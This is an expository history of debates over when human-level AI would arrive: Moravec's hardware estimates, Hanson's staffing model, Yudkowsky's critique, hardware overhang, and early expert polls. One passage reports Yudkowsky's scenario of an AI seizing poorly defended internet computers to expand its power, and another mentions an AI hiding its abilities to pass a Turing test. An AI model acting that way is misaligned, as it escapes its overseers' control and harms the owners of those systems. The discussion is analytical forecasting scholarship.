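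The computer scientist Wlodzislaw Duch had a similar complaint, that Japan's Fifth Generation project had advertised how many logical inferences its machines would make each second but had achieved little. He thought that speed was necessary but that a machine also needed the right structure. Moravec asked in return whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. A mouse's brain is only about 1,000 times smaller than a person's, while AI researchers had been using computers with a hundred million times less power than a brain.

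That is a good reason to think that the programs of the 1970s could not have matched people, however well designed they were. But it doesn't show that enough computing power would produce intelligence. Elephants, for example, have larger brains than humans but don't have human-level intelligence.

### The staffing scenarios

Moravec kept thinking about Hanson's question about firing researchers, and a few days later he sent a simple model. He assumed that a researcher costs $100,000 a year, as does a workstation with support. The workstation starts at 100 MIPS, human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, and the price of computing halves every year. With 1,000 researchers, the field costs $200 million a year, and each workstation is powerful enough for human-level AI after 20 years.

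In the other three scenarios, Moravec imagined firing some of the researchers and spending the money on faster computers for the rest. With 500 researchers left, each had twice the original computing power, and AI arrived in year 19. With 125 left, each had eight times the original power, and AI arrived in year 17. With ten left, each had a $10 million supercomputer with a hundred times the original power, and AI arrived in year 14.

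These calculations leave out the salaries he saved. Firing 500 people frees $50 million in workstation spending and another $50 million in pay. The remaining 500 already spend $50 million on computing, so they would have $150 million in total, or three times the original amount each. Each researcher's salary is $0.1 million a year, so *n* researchers can each have (200 − 0.1*n*)/*n* million dollars of computing a year. The table recalculates the scenarios using the whole budget.

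| Researchers | Computing each, in Moravec's version | Years needed | Computing each, with saved salaries | Years needed | Researcher-years of work by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1× | 19.9 | 1× | 19.9 | 19,900 |
| 500 | 2× | 18.9 | 3× | 18.3 | 9,200 |
| 125 | 8× | 16.9 | 15× | 16.0 | 2,000 |
| 10 | 100× | 13.3 | 199× | 12.3 | 120 |

The correction helps Hanson only slightly. It brings each date forward by a year or less, because doubling the money for computers saves just one year when prices halve every year. For the same reason, Moravec had no interest in a crash programme. When a reader, David Villa, asked why someone shouldn't buy a supercomputer for AI immediately, Moravec said he would rather work patiently "towards AI around 2020" than campaign for a hugely expensive project that might bring it a few years sooner.

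The last column shows how much human effort the plan would take. Ten researchers would have the hardware almost eight years earlier than a thousand would, but by then they would have done less than a hundredth as much work. If the necessary discoveries take 2,000 researcher-years, 125 people would finish in year 16, just as their computers become fast enough, while ten people would need 200 years.

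Moravec said that ten researchers could not do enough trial and error, since many contributions depend on luck, "and luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". He had also conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if somebody gave a few researchers 100 trillion operations a second overnight. He still held that computing power was the pacing factor under the conditions of 1998.

This claim is more modest than the one Moravec started with. If a thousand people are already at work and have more ideas than their machines can test, faster machines will speed them up. Whether that was true depends on how much work the problem needs, which the model leaves out. Hanson replied that Moravec had to say how many trials AI requires, what each costs, and how the rate of successful trials depends on both researchers and machines. Neither man had the numbers to complete the model. Hanson also noted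 that without some penalty for adding people too quickly, the best plan would be to stop all research immediately and hire millions of researchers once the hardware became cheap enough.

Moravec argued that the number of trials was manageable. Natural evolution had produced human intelligence with at most about 10^18 survival experiments, including failures, and he thought engineers had already repeated much of evolution's progress. But 10^18 is an upper limit on evolution's trials, and it is very little help in estimating how many a laboratory would need.

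### Yudkowsky's critique

More than twenty years later, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) attacked the whole method of forecasting AI from the brain, using an imaginary conversation that begins with Moravec in 1988. Yudkowsky was mainly answering a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, that estimated how much computing it would take to train a machine comparable to a brain. *Biological Anchors*, a review of the dispute, gives the report's forecast as a 10% chance of "transformative AI" by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052.

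In Yudkowsky's account, the date of AGI depends on three things:

- how much computing power is available;
- how much people know about building minds;
- how much computing power AGI requires at any given level of that knowledge.

AGI arrives when the computing power available, which is rising, reaches the power required, which falls as knowledge grows. Forecasters can plot available power, as Moravec did, but they can't plot required power, because they have no good measure of knowledge and almost nothing is known about how it affects that requirement.

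The same trend in computer prices can lead to very different waits, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that computers have a millionth of a brain's computing power and double in speed every year. If general intelligence needs as much power as a brain uses, and that requirement never changes, the wait is 20 years. If better methods also halve the requirement every two years, the wait drops to 13 years. But if the methods available at the start need 10,000 times more power than a brain uses, the wait is 33 years without better methods and 22 with them.

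Yudkowsky's imaginary Moravec replies that an error of three orders of magnitude is only ten years of Moore's law. The same point made Sandberg's objection seem minor. Yudkowsky didn't accept that the error had to be so small. He argued that measuring the brain shows how much computing evolution's design uses, and a human design may use computing in a completely different way. He also noted that a brain runs on about 20 watts, and nobody expects AGI to appear when computers can draw that much power.

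The analogy is a little unfair, since computing is much closer to what a mind does than drawing power is, but the gap he identified is real. In all four of his staffing scenarios, Moravec keeps the requirement at 100 million MIPS for as long as two decades, whatever researchers learn in that time.

Moravec's estimate also left out training. It covered the computing power needed to run a mind, but a machine that learns from examples may need far more to train than to run. Yudkowsky thought it unfair to blame Moravec for this, because programmers in 1988 mostly wrote a program, such as one for chess, and then ran it without a huge training phase. By 1998, Moravec had part of the idea. He expected factories to train robot minds on computers perhaps 1,000 times more powerful than a robot could carry, and then copy the results into each machine.

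Several readers defended Moravec in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay. Carl Shulman argued that the computing used in AI had grown by many orders of magnitude and the human labour by only a few, so forecasters should focus most on computing. Vanessa Kosoy objected that a constant amount of labour still produces better algorithms every year. She doubted that the old methods for playing games or classifying images could match the new ones with any reasonable amount of extra computing power.

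Others said that Yudkowsky had got the forecast wrong. His imaginary Moravec predicts strong AI around 2010, based on the 1988 book *Mind Children*. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, quoted what seemed to be the source, a sentence in which Moravec expected $10 million supercomputers to reach the necessary 10 trillion operations a second before 2010 and $1,000 personal computers to do so by 2030. Christiano read this as a forecast of something between 2010 and 2030, with wide error bars. Daniel Kokotajlo found a forecast in the book of human-equivalent computing on a personal computer in 40 years, which points to 2028. When another commenter cited the 1998 article, Yudkowsky replied that Moravec might have revised his argument after seeing ten more years pass.

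The critics were probably right about the date. Moravec writes in his own history that by the mid-1980s he had given up on an AI supercomputer and was already predicting a $10,000 machine for 2020 or 2030.

However, correcting the date doesn't supply the missing function. The pseudonymous writer Gwern tried to defend Moravec against that objection too, by reading the 1998 article as claiming that cheap computing is a prerequisite and that serious research can begin only once it exists. But Moravec was less cautious than that. He wrote in *Power and Presence* that the growth of computing power sets the pace for intelligent machines, and in his staffing scenarios AI arrives in the same year as the hardware, if researchers have found the right program by then.

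## Or were algorithms or knowledge missing?

McCarthy, Moravec's adviser, thought that computers were already fast enough and that the field lacked theory. Moravec recalls McCarthy's joke that it would take "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". This was the orthodox view in the early 1970s, and other researchers thought Moravec's first estimate of the brain's power, a trillion operations a second, was horribly pessimistic.

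Their computers ran at about a million operations a second. So McCarthy could be right only if better theory would reduce the computation needed by a factor of a million, or if intelligence needs very little of what the brain does. Better methods sometimes save that much. To find a name in an alphabetical list of a billion names, a program that starts at the top has to check half a billion of them on average. A program can instead check the middle name, discard the half that cannot contain the target, and repeat, which takes about 30 checks. But nobody had found a comparable shortcut for vision or common sense, and anyone who agreed with McCarthy had no trend from which to estimate a date, because nobody can predict when theoretical breakthroughs will come.

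A change of mind about algorithms can also greatly change the estimate of the hardware needed. Yudkowsky (2001), in *What's in store for 2008?*, told a mailing list that he had once imagined the whole human race networking its computers to build the first seed AI. He now believed he had worked out how to build it himself on a Beowulf network, a cluster of ordinary computers. Samantha Atkins, another list member, asked where he had written this up and how he planned to fund and staff it. Her questions were fair, since his lower estimate depended on a design that nobody had tested.

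### Legg's case for algorithms

Legg came to a similar conclusion in December 2009, when computers were thousands of times faster. He had plotted 50 years of speeds for the world's fastest computers and expected them to reach about 10^18 FLOPS by 2020, which Sandberg and Bostrom thought a simulation of the brain's spiking neurons would need. A desktop computer with two high-end graphics cards could already reach about 10^13 FLOPS when multiplying matrices, a tenth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. Legg had also read that weaker graphics cards trained large neural networks about 100 times faster than an ordinary processor.

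One of Legg's readers objected that the brain runs on 30 watts, so computer designers must be taking the wrong approach. Legg replied that a processor's energy use rises with the square of its speed. At a tenth of the speed, a core uses a hundredth of the energy, so 100 slow cores use no more energy than one fast core and do ten times as much work, if the work divides neatly among them. Graphics cards were moving toward many slow cores, but were still many orders of magnitude away from the brain's design.

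Legg concluded that computing power was probably no longer the obstacle and that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. He still thought faster computers would help, partly because researchers could test ideas more quickly. A researcher whose experiments take 100 days can try three or four ideas a year, but with a hundredfold speed-up could try one a day. Faster computers would also make less efficient algorithms workable. If computers are a thousand times more powerful than a mind needs, the first working design can be a thousand times less efficient than the best one.

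Legg took much of his confidence from neuroscience. The brain looked to him like a fairly sensible AGI design, especially in its use of reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards. It seems to use a method called temporal difference learning. For example, a rat in a maze might expect two drops of juice, then turn a corner and recognise a passage that usually leads to five. A temporal difference learner immediately raises its estimate for the place it has just left, without waiting for the juice. The brain also seems to switch between habits and planning with a model of the world. Leading experts told Legg that they already had a pretty good idea of how all this worked.

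The cortex was a much harder problem, and Legg did not expect neuroscientists to be of much use there for at least five years. He guessed that machine learning would produce a substitute within ten, and he named several candidates:

- **Deep belief networks** learn features of their input in layers, with each layer finding patterns in the one below.
- **Temporal graphical models** use probabilities to describe how the hidden causes of events change over time.
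- **Liquid computation** sends the input through a fixed tangle of connected units and trains only the part that reads the result.
- **Slow feature analysis** looks for quantities that change slowly. When a dog runs across a scene, the individual pixels flicker, but the presence of the dog is constant.

Legg expected this work to lead to models that could predict sensory input at many levels of detail and over many timescales. Hawkins had a similar aim, though Legg found little original in Hawkins's book and recommended it mainly to beginners.

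Another reader had gone through a fair number of neuroscience papers and found nothing distinctly relevant to AGI. Legg answered that hints from the brain shrink the range of possible designs exponentially. If every hint rules out half the designs, 20 hints leave only one in a million. But a designer facing 1,000 yes-or-no decisions would still have 980 left to make. Goertzel was less optimistic about learning from the brain. He thought scientists did not understand higher-level cognition at all, and that it would be a while before neuroscience could guide anyone building a general intelligence.

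### Schmidhuber's case for hardware

Schmidhuber (2006), a contributor to Goertzel's first AGI book, judged in a survey for an anniversary meeting that practical AI had advanced in the 1990s and 2000s largely because a euro bought about 1,000 times more computing power every decade. He saw "few if any obvious fundamental algorithmic breakthroughs". In his account, Kasparov had lost to a fast machine that ran a fairly standard algorithm, and simple but computationally demanding statistical methods for recognising speech, translating text and analysing images had become feasible mainly because personal computers could now run them.

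He also blamed weak hardware for the failed predictions of human-level AI in the 1960s and 1970s, when machines had a tiny fraction of the brain's power, whereas McCarthy would have blamed inadequate theory.

Schmidhuber and Legg disagree less than they seem to. Schmidhuber was explaining progress on tasks for which people already had a usable method and needed a fast enough machine. Nobody could point to such a method for general intelligence, which is why Legg thought algorithms were the obstacle. A survey of recent successes also tends to favour hardware as the explanation, because it leaves out the problems that stayed unsolved on faster machines.

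Schmidhuber also did not think that speed alone would be enough. Supercomputers had about 1% of a brain's raw power in 2006. He expected computers to be at least a million times faster by 2031, which would give supercomputers the raw power of 10,000 brains. Many factory tasks would then become easy without fundamentally new algorithms. For more general abilities, he was convinced that theory and software would keep up.

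On the practical side, he had most hope for recurrent neural networks. Most learning programs of the time used a fixed window of recent input. A program that receives only the last ten inputs cannot learn that the one before them matters, and a wider window means more parameters to learn. A recurrent network feeds its activity back into itself, so it can carry information forward for as long as it is useful. Early versions lost information too quickly, but Schmidhuber and Sepp Hochreiter had published a solution in 1997 called Long Short-Term Memory.

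On the theoretical side, Schmidhuber had designed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites any part of itself once it has proved that the change will bring it more reward. Like AIXI, it was far from practical use. He expected the theory and the practical methods to converge on machines that would outperform most people in many commercially valuable areas. He called this prediction trivial because so many experts would agree with it, though many others disagreed.

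He was more cautious about a pattern he saw in history, in which the intervals between great turning points keep halving and reach zero around 2040. He warned that he might be picking dates that suited him, since he was born in 1963 and would like to witness the event. People may also simply remember recent events in more detail.

### What $33,000 would buy

Ed Porter, a regular on Goertzel's AGI mailing list, tried to work out in June 2008 what an ordinary research group could do with the computers then on sale. He had been talking to Dave Hart about hardware for teams that used OpenCog, and afterwards he looked up server prices at Dell. Porter (2008), in *What Sort of Hardware $33K and $850K Buys Today*, described two systems:

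| | One server | 24 linked servers |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $33,000 | $850,000 |
| Processor cores | 16 | 384 |
| Memory | 128 gigabytes | 3 terabytes |
| Scattered memory updates a second | 160 million | 3.8 billion |

The last row mattered most to him. In a design like Goertzel's, activity spreads along links to items that may be anywhere in memory. Each update takes a read and a write, and a scattered access takes about 50 billionths of a second, during which the processor may be idle. A count of instructions per second does not include this delay. Moravec had run into a related problem with the Connection Machine.

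Porter compared the larger system with a rat's cortex, which he estimated to have 60 million neurons with 10,000 synapses each, or 600 billion synapses. Three terabytes of memory would allow five bytes for each synapse, so he thought the system could hold roughly as much information as the rat's brain. But if each neuron fires once a second, the cortex makes 600 billion synaptic updates a second, and Porter calculated that the computer would run at about 1/200 of that speed. A program that could read its memory in order might reach about a third of the rat's speed, but Porter feared this would work much less well on a sparse network of links. He also warned that some of his figures might be two to five times too high.

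He thought these systems were good enough to test designs and show their promise, and he hoped that tens or hundreds of student projects would be using them within a year or so. He did not claim that $850,000 would buy a human-level machine.

Loosemore replied that the real problem was understanding how to do it. Porter insisted that researchers did know how to build much of an AGI, given the hardware he expected to cost less than $3 million in six years. He admitted that they did not yet know how to make all the parts work together well automatically. This was a large concession, because Goertzel's hopes for his design depended on the parts working together. On 28 June Loosemore wrote that people had said exactly the same thing every year since 1970, and had always justified it by their belief that it would work.

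Porter did not think this applied to him. As a student at Harvard he had spent a year on a reading list from Minsky, and by 1970 he had decided that Minsky's forecast was ridiculous. He thought then that a human-level machine would need deep knowledge from experience, many terabytes of memory to hold it, and fast access to large parts of that memory. No AGI researcher had ever had a machine with memory like that, so his prediction could not have failed yet. Loosemore asked whether Porter had ever estimated the number of concepts in a brain or experiences in a lifetime, or only had a hunch.

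Porter also listed recent results that he thought had changed the situation:

- Thomas Serre and Tomaso Poggio of MIT had built a vision system that learned a hierarchy of features and recognised objects well at a glance.
- Geoffrey Hinton had found a way to train neural networks with layers of 2,000, 500 and 1,000 hidden units, which read handwritten digits surprisingly well.
- Robert Hecht-Nielsen's system read a sentence and produced a second one that reasonably followed it. The system had learned from a large body of text, and nobody had taught it grammar or the meanings of words.

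Loosemore was scornful. He thought recognising an object at a glance was very different from learning to use abstract concepts. He asked whether Hinton's method could represent structured knowledge, and whether it would see a letter "A" in two people leaning together and holding something horizontal between them at waist height. He had not yet read Hinton's paper, but he assumed the answers were no.

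Loosemore was right that none of these systems came close to general intelligence, but he passed over Porter's observation that all three learned from examples. Porter thought the same methods could do many other jobs and would benefit from better hardware. That made the systems a better reason for hope than the mere belief Loosemore accused him of, and Hinton's work later grew into deep learning. Porter had much less evidence for his confidence in Novamente. Goertzel had promised the list a detailed account of his ideas soon, and Loosemore wrote that they would see.

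### The complex systems objection

Loosemore had a more specific reason to distrust the designs, one he had been raising for years. He tried to explain it to Yudkowsky on the SL4 list in *The Relevance of Complex Systems* (2005), and later cited a chapter in the 2006 workshop volume as his published argument. In a complex system, as he used the term, nobody can work out the behaviour of the whole from the rules that the parts follow, or work backwards from the desired behaviour to the rules.

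The standard example is the Game of Life, played on a grid of cells. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. One pattern of five live cells crawls diagonally across the grid forever, although none of the rules involves movement. A designer who wanted a crawling pattern without knowing these rules would have no formula for finding them. He could try all 262,144 rule sets of this type, but the possible mechanisms for a mind are far too numerous to try.

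Loosemore thought that most AI researchers ignored this difficulty. They saw that people's judgements roughly follow some formal system, such as Bayesian inference, which adjusts probabilities based on evidence, and assumed that the mind uses the same system. *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4* compares them to the ancient astronomers who kept adding circles to their models of the planets' paths, which made the models fit better but did not explain what moved the planets.

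He told the AGI list an invented story to show what might go wrong. In it, evolution built minds from units that each represent a concept and constantly compete with one another. Someone who looked inside would find 99% of this sensible and might build a tidy version without the competition. If intelligence depended on the balance of that competition, the tidy version would not work. The missing 1% would also be almost impossible to find, because examining the mechanism would not show what it did for the whole mind. The builder would have to search through every possible mechanism.

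Loosemore therefore tried to stay as close as possible to the human design and to put off detailed decisions, since a single early commitment might rule out every solution. He also wanted researchers to build and test large numbers of systems rather than spend years on one. This would take a lot of computing power, so even a researcher who thought the methods were wrong had a use for better hardware.

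Loosemore presented this as an argument about risk and admitted that nobody could ever measure the risk exactly. His main evidence was AI's 50 years of failure, which one would expect if he was right. But AI could also have failed because computers were too slow, as Moravec thought, or because programs had too little knowledge.

In April 2008 Loosemore made a much stronger claim on his blog. He named four features: memory, development over time, individual identity and nonlinearity (effects out of proportion to their causes). He claimed that nobody understood any system whose parts interact in all four ways, and that no engineer had made one behave as planned. Porter asked the list for counterexamples and received several. He offered Google's network of computers himself, which arguably has all four features and generally works as its engineers intended. Loosemore then limited the claim to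 a powerful AGI, without saying how powerful a system had to be before it became impossible to design.

Goertzel took the weaker version seriously. He agreed that an AGI would contain a lot of complexity and that its designers probably could not tune all its parameters from outside. He replied that a well-designed system could tune many of them itself. Loosemore accepted that this would help, but thought designers would still have to test different mechanisms themselves.

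Loosemore also assumes that the designer learns nothing from a near miss. A small change to the rules of the Game of Life can destroy everything interesting in it, but a small change to one connection in a neural network usually makes the output slightly better or worse. A training program can therefore improve millions of connections step by step without anyone knowing what each should do. Complexity is a much smaller obstacle for a system that learns this way than for one that people design by hand.

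### Where would the knowledge come from?

Porter's belief that a mind needs deep knowledge from experience was close to the knowledge-limited view. On that view, a clever program that knows almost nothing will learn slowly, because people understand new things by relating them to what they already know. For example, a reader who has never heard of money, cooking or hunger will learn almost nothing from a restaurant review.

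This was Lenat's reason for writing knowledge into Cyc by hand. He hoped the program would eventually contain enough knowledge to read and ask questions, and could then learn the rest itself. Hanson, who had asked Moravec whether knowledge would keep pace with hardware, was sympathetic and titled one of his 2008 blog posts "I Heart Cyc".

Rough arithmetic suggests the plan was less absurd than it sounds. Someone who learned one fact every waking minute for 20 years would know about seven million facts. Cyc's staff had entered a million in about 100 person-years, so at that rate seven million would take 700 person-years, which a large project could manage. If the person learned a fact every ten seconds instead, the total would be 42 million, and entering them would take 4,200 person-years.

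The plan's main weakness is its assumption that knowledge consists of facts people can write down. Few people can state how they recognise a friend's walk or how hard to grip an egg. Even if each fact is correct, a program still has to find the few that matter in a given situation.

Learning from text took far fewer resources. Schmidhuber thought recent progress had come not only from faster hardware but also from the web, which gave researchers access to all kinds of data. Hecht-Nielsen's sentences showed that a program could pick up some grammar and meaning from text alone. The usual worry was that writers leave out what every reader knows. A recipe, for example, rarely mentions that an egg will fall if the cook lets go of it. A program might still infer such facts from indirect evidence, such as stories about broken eggs, but in 2008 nobody knew how much it could learn this way.

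Others wanted machines to learn as infants do, by acting in the world through a body. Goertzel (2004), in *Post-Embodied AI*, argued that people learn to think largely while learning to use their bodies, and that even words such as "above" and "through" show the influence of physical space. But he wanted to combine this approach with methods that don't use a body. Schmidhuber wrote that by 2006 researchers almost universally accepted that a body was important. He thought the mathematics of AIXI already allowed for one.

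A learner with a body also needs a reason to explore. Schmidhuber proposed rewarding it whenever it gets better at predicting what it observes. Such a learner would soon get no reward from a blank wall, which it can already predict, or from random noise, which it can never learn to predict. It would spend its time on things where its predictions were still improving.

However, learning through a body is slow, because a faster computer does not let a robot repeat a physical trial, such as dropping a cup, any faster. Researchers can use many robots, or a simulated world as Goertzel did with his virtual animals, but a simulation contains only the physics that somebody has programmed.

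These choices also affect how much hardware and which algorithms a project needs. A program that learns from text or through a body needs fewer people than Cyc did, but it needs a good learning algorithm and enough computing power to process that experience. Porter required many terabytes because of his belief about knowledge, so for him the hardware-limited and knowledge-limited views were almost the same.

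### What if the algorithms came last?

The dispute also mattered in practice because the order in which hardware, algorithms and knowledge arrived could determine how suddenly AGI appeared. Grace (2015), in *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, describes two possible outcomes once large projects can afford as much computing as a brain uses. If the brain relies on easy algorithmic ideas, human-level AI might follow almost immediately. If it doesn't, having enough hardware is basically irrelevant.

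In that second case, computers would keep improving while researchers searched for the right algorithm. By the time somebody found it, there would be a **hardware overhang**, meaning more computing power than AGI needs. Suppose that in 2020 a large project can afford just enough computing power to run one human-level program, and that the amount it can afford doubles every two years. If researchers don't find the algorithm until 2040, the project can immediately run about 1,000 copies, or perhaps a single copy 1,000 times as fast.

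Sandberg and Carl Shulman, then working with the Singularity Institute, presented this argument at a conference in October 2010. In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg (2010) explains that someone who thinks hardware is the limit should expect the first AGI to use nearly all the computing its builders can afford, so that it would grow no faster than hardware does. Someone who thinks software is the limit should expect AGI to come later, with a large overhang and a sudden jump in ability. He and Shulman thought it was hard to argue coherently that AGI would arrive both late and smoothly.

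They leaned towards software as the limit. Faster machines had produced some major improvements in areas such as chess and computer vision, but better software often seemed to bring larger ones. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 without a comparable improvement in AI. Moravec could have replied that little of this growth had reached AI programs before 1990.

Sandberg and Shulman attributed the slow progress to a serial bottleneck. Ideas build on earlier ideas, and experiments take time, so 10,000 people working for one year probably cannot achieve more than 1,000 people working for ten. This bottleneck also weakens their forecast of a sudden jump. If extra human researchers add so little, 1,000 copies of an AGI might not speed up AI research much either. One copy that thinks 1,000 times faster would help more, but it would still have to wait for experimental results.

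Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about sudden jumps in AI ability in a long exchange of blog posts in late 2008, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" means a very rapid rise in ability as an AI improves itself. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which uses its tools to make better tools and keeps them to itself until it can take over most industries. He asked why people who would not believe UberTool's business plan should fear a small team of AIs that does the same thing.

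Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, who understood by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968, Engelbart's team had demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents. Yet the team never became radically more productive than everyone else, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson doubted that a few more key insights would have saved the team. Most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

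If AGI depends on many small insights, a large overhang need not cause a sudden jump. Each insight would let programs make somewhat better use of the available computers, and people would see machines improve for years before any reached the human level. AGI could then arrive both late and gradually. The danger is greatest if McCarthy was right that a few great discoveries are missing, because the last one might suddenly make all the idle computing power useful.

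Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's tools were the wrong comparison because what mattered was how quickly a system's output becomes an input to its next improvement. Engelbart's tools helped people work but did not improve their brains, whereas an AI could rewrite the program that does its thinking. He also pointed out that an AI might take over all the poorly defended computers on the internet and then defend them against other AIs. In that case the overhang would include far more than the machines its builders had paid for. But the AI would have to be able to use them, and more computers would not help a program that gained nothing from its first thousand.

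Sandberg thought a late and sudden arrival would be especially dangerous, because developers would have little time to make the machines docile and would be strongly tempted to cut corners on safety to be first. One remedy was to solve the software problem sooner, while there was less spare hardware, but he presumed that anyone who could easily do this already would have. Another was to speed up brain emulation, though an unsolved problem in neuroscience could create an overhang there as well. He also mentioned slowing Moore's law, but asked who would want to do that. Even milder precautions would be hard to maintain, since few people would expect a breakthrough after decades of disappointing results.

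## When did they expect human-level AI?

In the 2000s, most AGI researchers who gave a date expected human-level AI before the middle of this century. At a 2006 anniversary meeting of mainstream AI researchers, most of those who voted on the question expected it after 2056 or never. These figures come from a few small polls. Each poll defined human-level AI differently, and its respondents mostly came from a single conference. Part of the gap therefore reflects who was asked and how they understood the question.

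### The Dartmouth anniversary

At AI@50, the anniversary meeting at Dartmouth College, the organisers James Moor and Carey Heckman had the audience answer multiple-choice questions with wireless voting devices. The audience included the surviving participants of the 1956 conference, other prominent AI researchers, some graduate students funded by the American defence research agency DARPA, and a few theoreticians. The organisers did not publish the results, but the philosopher Vincent Müller, who had attended, later obtained them. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016) includes three of the questions.

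One of them asked for the earliest date at which machines would be able to simulate "learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". The phrase echoes the founders' 1955 proposal for the original conference. There were 123 answers:

| Earliest date | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 6 | 5% |
| 11 to 25 years | 3 | 2% |
| 26 to 50 years | 14 | 11% |
| More than 50 years | 50 | 41% |
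| Never | 50 | 41% |

Only 23 people (19%) thought it could happen by 2056. But the audience was much less pessimistic when asked how soon people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought. Of the 110 who answered, 51 (46%) said within 50 years and only 15 (14%) said never.

Some of the difference arises because knowing enough to build something is easier than building it. The word "every" probably explains some of it too, because someone who thought machines would one day do science and run companies but never have a sense of humour would have to answer "never" to the broader question. So the result does not show that 41% of the audience thought AGI impossible in Goertzel's or Wang's sense.

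### Klein's poll and AGI-09

In August 2007 Bruce Klein, who had organised the first AGI workshop with Goertzel, ran an online poll with one question, "When will AI surpass human-level intelligence?" The median of the 888 replies fell between 2030 and 2050. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) describes the respondents only as acquaintances of someone enthusiastic about AGI, and Sandberg and Bostrom say in *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011) that AI optimists dominated the poll. If nearly all the respondents came from the same circle, the large sample does little to make the result representative.

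The AGI-09 survey was much smaller but far more detailed. Ben Goertzel, Seth Baum and Ted Goertzel questioned 21 people at the conference in March 2009. Eleven were academics, including six doctoral students. Most of the others worked for companies or independent research groups, and one was a patent attorney. Seventeen said they were actively doing AI research.

The survey team asked when AI would reach four milestones: passing a Turing test (holding a conversation well enough to pass as human), solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil, doing Nobel-quality science, and going beyond the human level. Respondents gave a best guess and also dates for several levels of confidence. These are the medians for the first three milestones:

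| Milestone | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-grade problems | 2020 | 2030 | 2075 |
| Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Nobel-quality science | 2020 | 2045 | 2100 |

*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports that respondents agreed only that superhuman AI would not come before the other milestones, although the median answers suggest an orderly progression from child to adult to genius. One respondent expected Nobel-quality science to be easier than the Turing test, because a machine has to hide its superior abilities to pass as human. Another thought both needed the same intelligence, but that the Turing test also required faking human irrationality and emotion. A third thought that progress in language processing might let a program pass a third-grade exam without being as intelligent as a child.

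If a program can reach a milestone without the ability that the milestone is supposed to indicate, even an accurate forecast of the milestone may be wrong as a forecast of AGI. The Turing test was also ambiguous. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* reports that some respondents asked which version to consider, and the survey team steered them towards an hour-long test because a chatbot might pass a five-minute one by cheating. We don't know which version the other respondents had in mind.

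With only 21 respondents, small differences mean very little. A blog post, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010), called it odd that 42% (nine people) expected a machine to pass the Turing test in ten to twenty years but only 38% (eight people) expected third-grade ability in the same period.

The respondents strongly agreed that combining many approaches was better than relying on one. No single technique had much support, though probability theory did best. This favours designs like Goertzel's over Wang's attempt to extend one technique into a complete mind. However, the respondents filled in paper forms that were not anonymous, and Goertzel was one of the people collecting them, so some may have been a little kinder to his approach.

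### What would $100 billion a year change?

The survey team also asked how the dates would change if AGI research received $100 billion a year. Because of a typo, some forms said $1 billion. According to AI Impacts, the answers moved by only a few years either way.

Many respondents thought AGI needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few dedicated people, and that money could not buy those breakthroughs. Several expected massive funding to slow the work down because researchers would turn to administration and making money. One feared that it would corrupt the field and suppress dissent. Others recalled the failure of Japan's Fifth Generation project and favored modest grants for many groups with different approaches. Another argued that researchers would need tools built with earlier tools to create AGI, and that these would take time to mature regardless of funding.

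Someone who held the hardware-limited view should have expected a larger shift. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI projects were spending $10 million a year on computers and that all the new money went on computers too. Then $100 billion would multiply their computing power by 10,000, which is about 13 doublings. This would bring the necessary hardware forward by 13 years if computing prices halve every year, or by 27 if they halve every two years. The mistaken figure of $1 billion would still buy a hundredfold increase, bringing the hardware forward by 7 to 13 years. The typing error makes it impossible to say exactly what respondents thought $100 billion would achieve, but a shift of a few years is smaller than the hardware-limited view implies for either sum.

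So most of these researchers apparently did not think computing power was the main thing missing, though this doesn't show that they were right. The question was also about research funding in general, and someone who expected administrators to waste the money might still have welcomed more computing power.

Goertzel and colleagues thought the scepticism was probably sincere, because the sceptics would benefit most from extra funding. That is plausible, though a researcher with an unfashionable design might expect most of the money in a $100 billion programme to go to others.

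### Did the polls agree?

Goertzel and colleagues concluded that their results broadly agreed with those of AI@50 and Klein's poll. They thought all three suggested that significant numbers of informed people considered AGI likely around the middle of the century, and plausibly sooner. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011) published the full results in a forecasting journal as *How long until human-level AI?* and argued that people should take the possibility of near-term human-level AI seriously.

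The claim of agreement is true only if 23 voters at Dartmouth count as a significant number. The blog post *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010) reports that 15 of the 21 respondents at AGI-09, or 71%, expected a machine to pass the Turing test by the 2040s. At Dartmouth, 19% thought that machines could simulate all of human intelligence by 2056. The Dartmouth standard was higher, since a program can hold a conversation without having every human ability. But the Dartmouth question was also about the earliest possible date, which should come before a person's best guess. That second difference could make the real disagreement even larger than the percentages suggest.

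Klein's results match those from AGI-09, but Klein had been working with Goertzel since 2005, and his acquaintances probably included many people who attended AGI conferences or read the same mailing lists. The two polls are therefore more like two samples of one community than independent confirmation. Sandberg suspected something similar in a blog post, *When will we get our robot overlords?* (2011). He wrote that his own survey fitted with AGI-09 and Klein's, and that the people who answer such surveys seem to share "a fairly similar mental model". He did not mention AI@50, whose results fit much less well.

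### Two polls in Oxford

Sandberg's survey took place at a conference on machine intelligence in Oxford in January 2011. He and Bostrom defined human-level machine intelligence as a system that can replace humans in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. They collected 35 anonymous forms, a response rate of about 41%. The median dates were 2028 for a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence, 2050 for 50% and 2150 for 90%.

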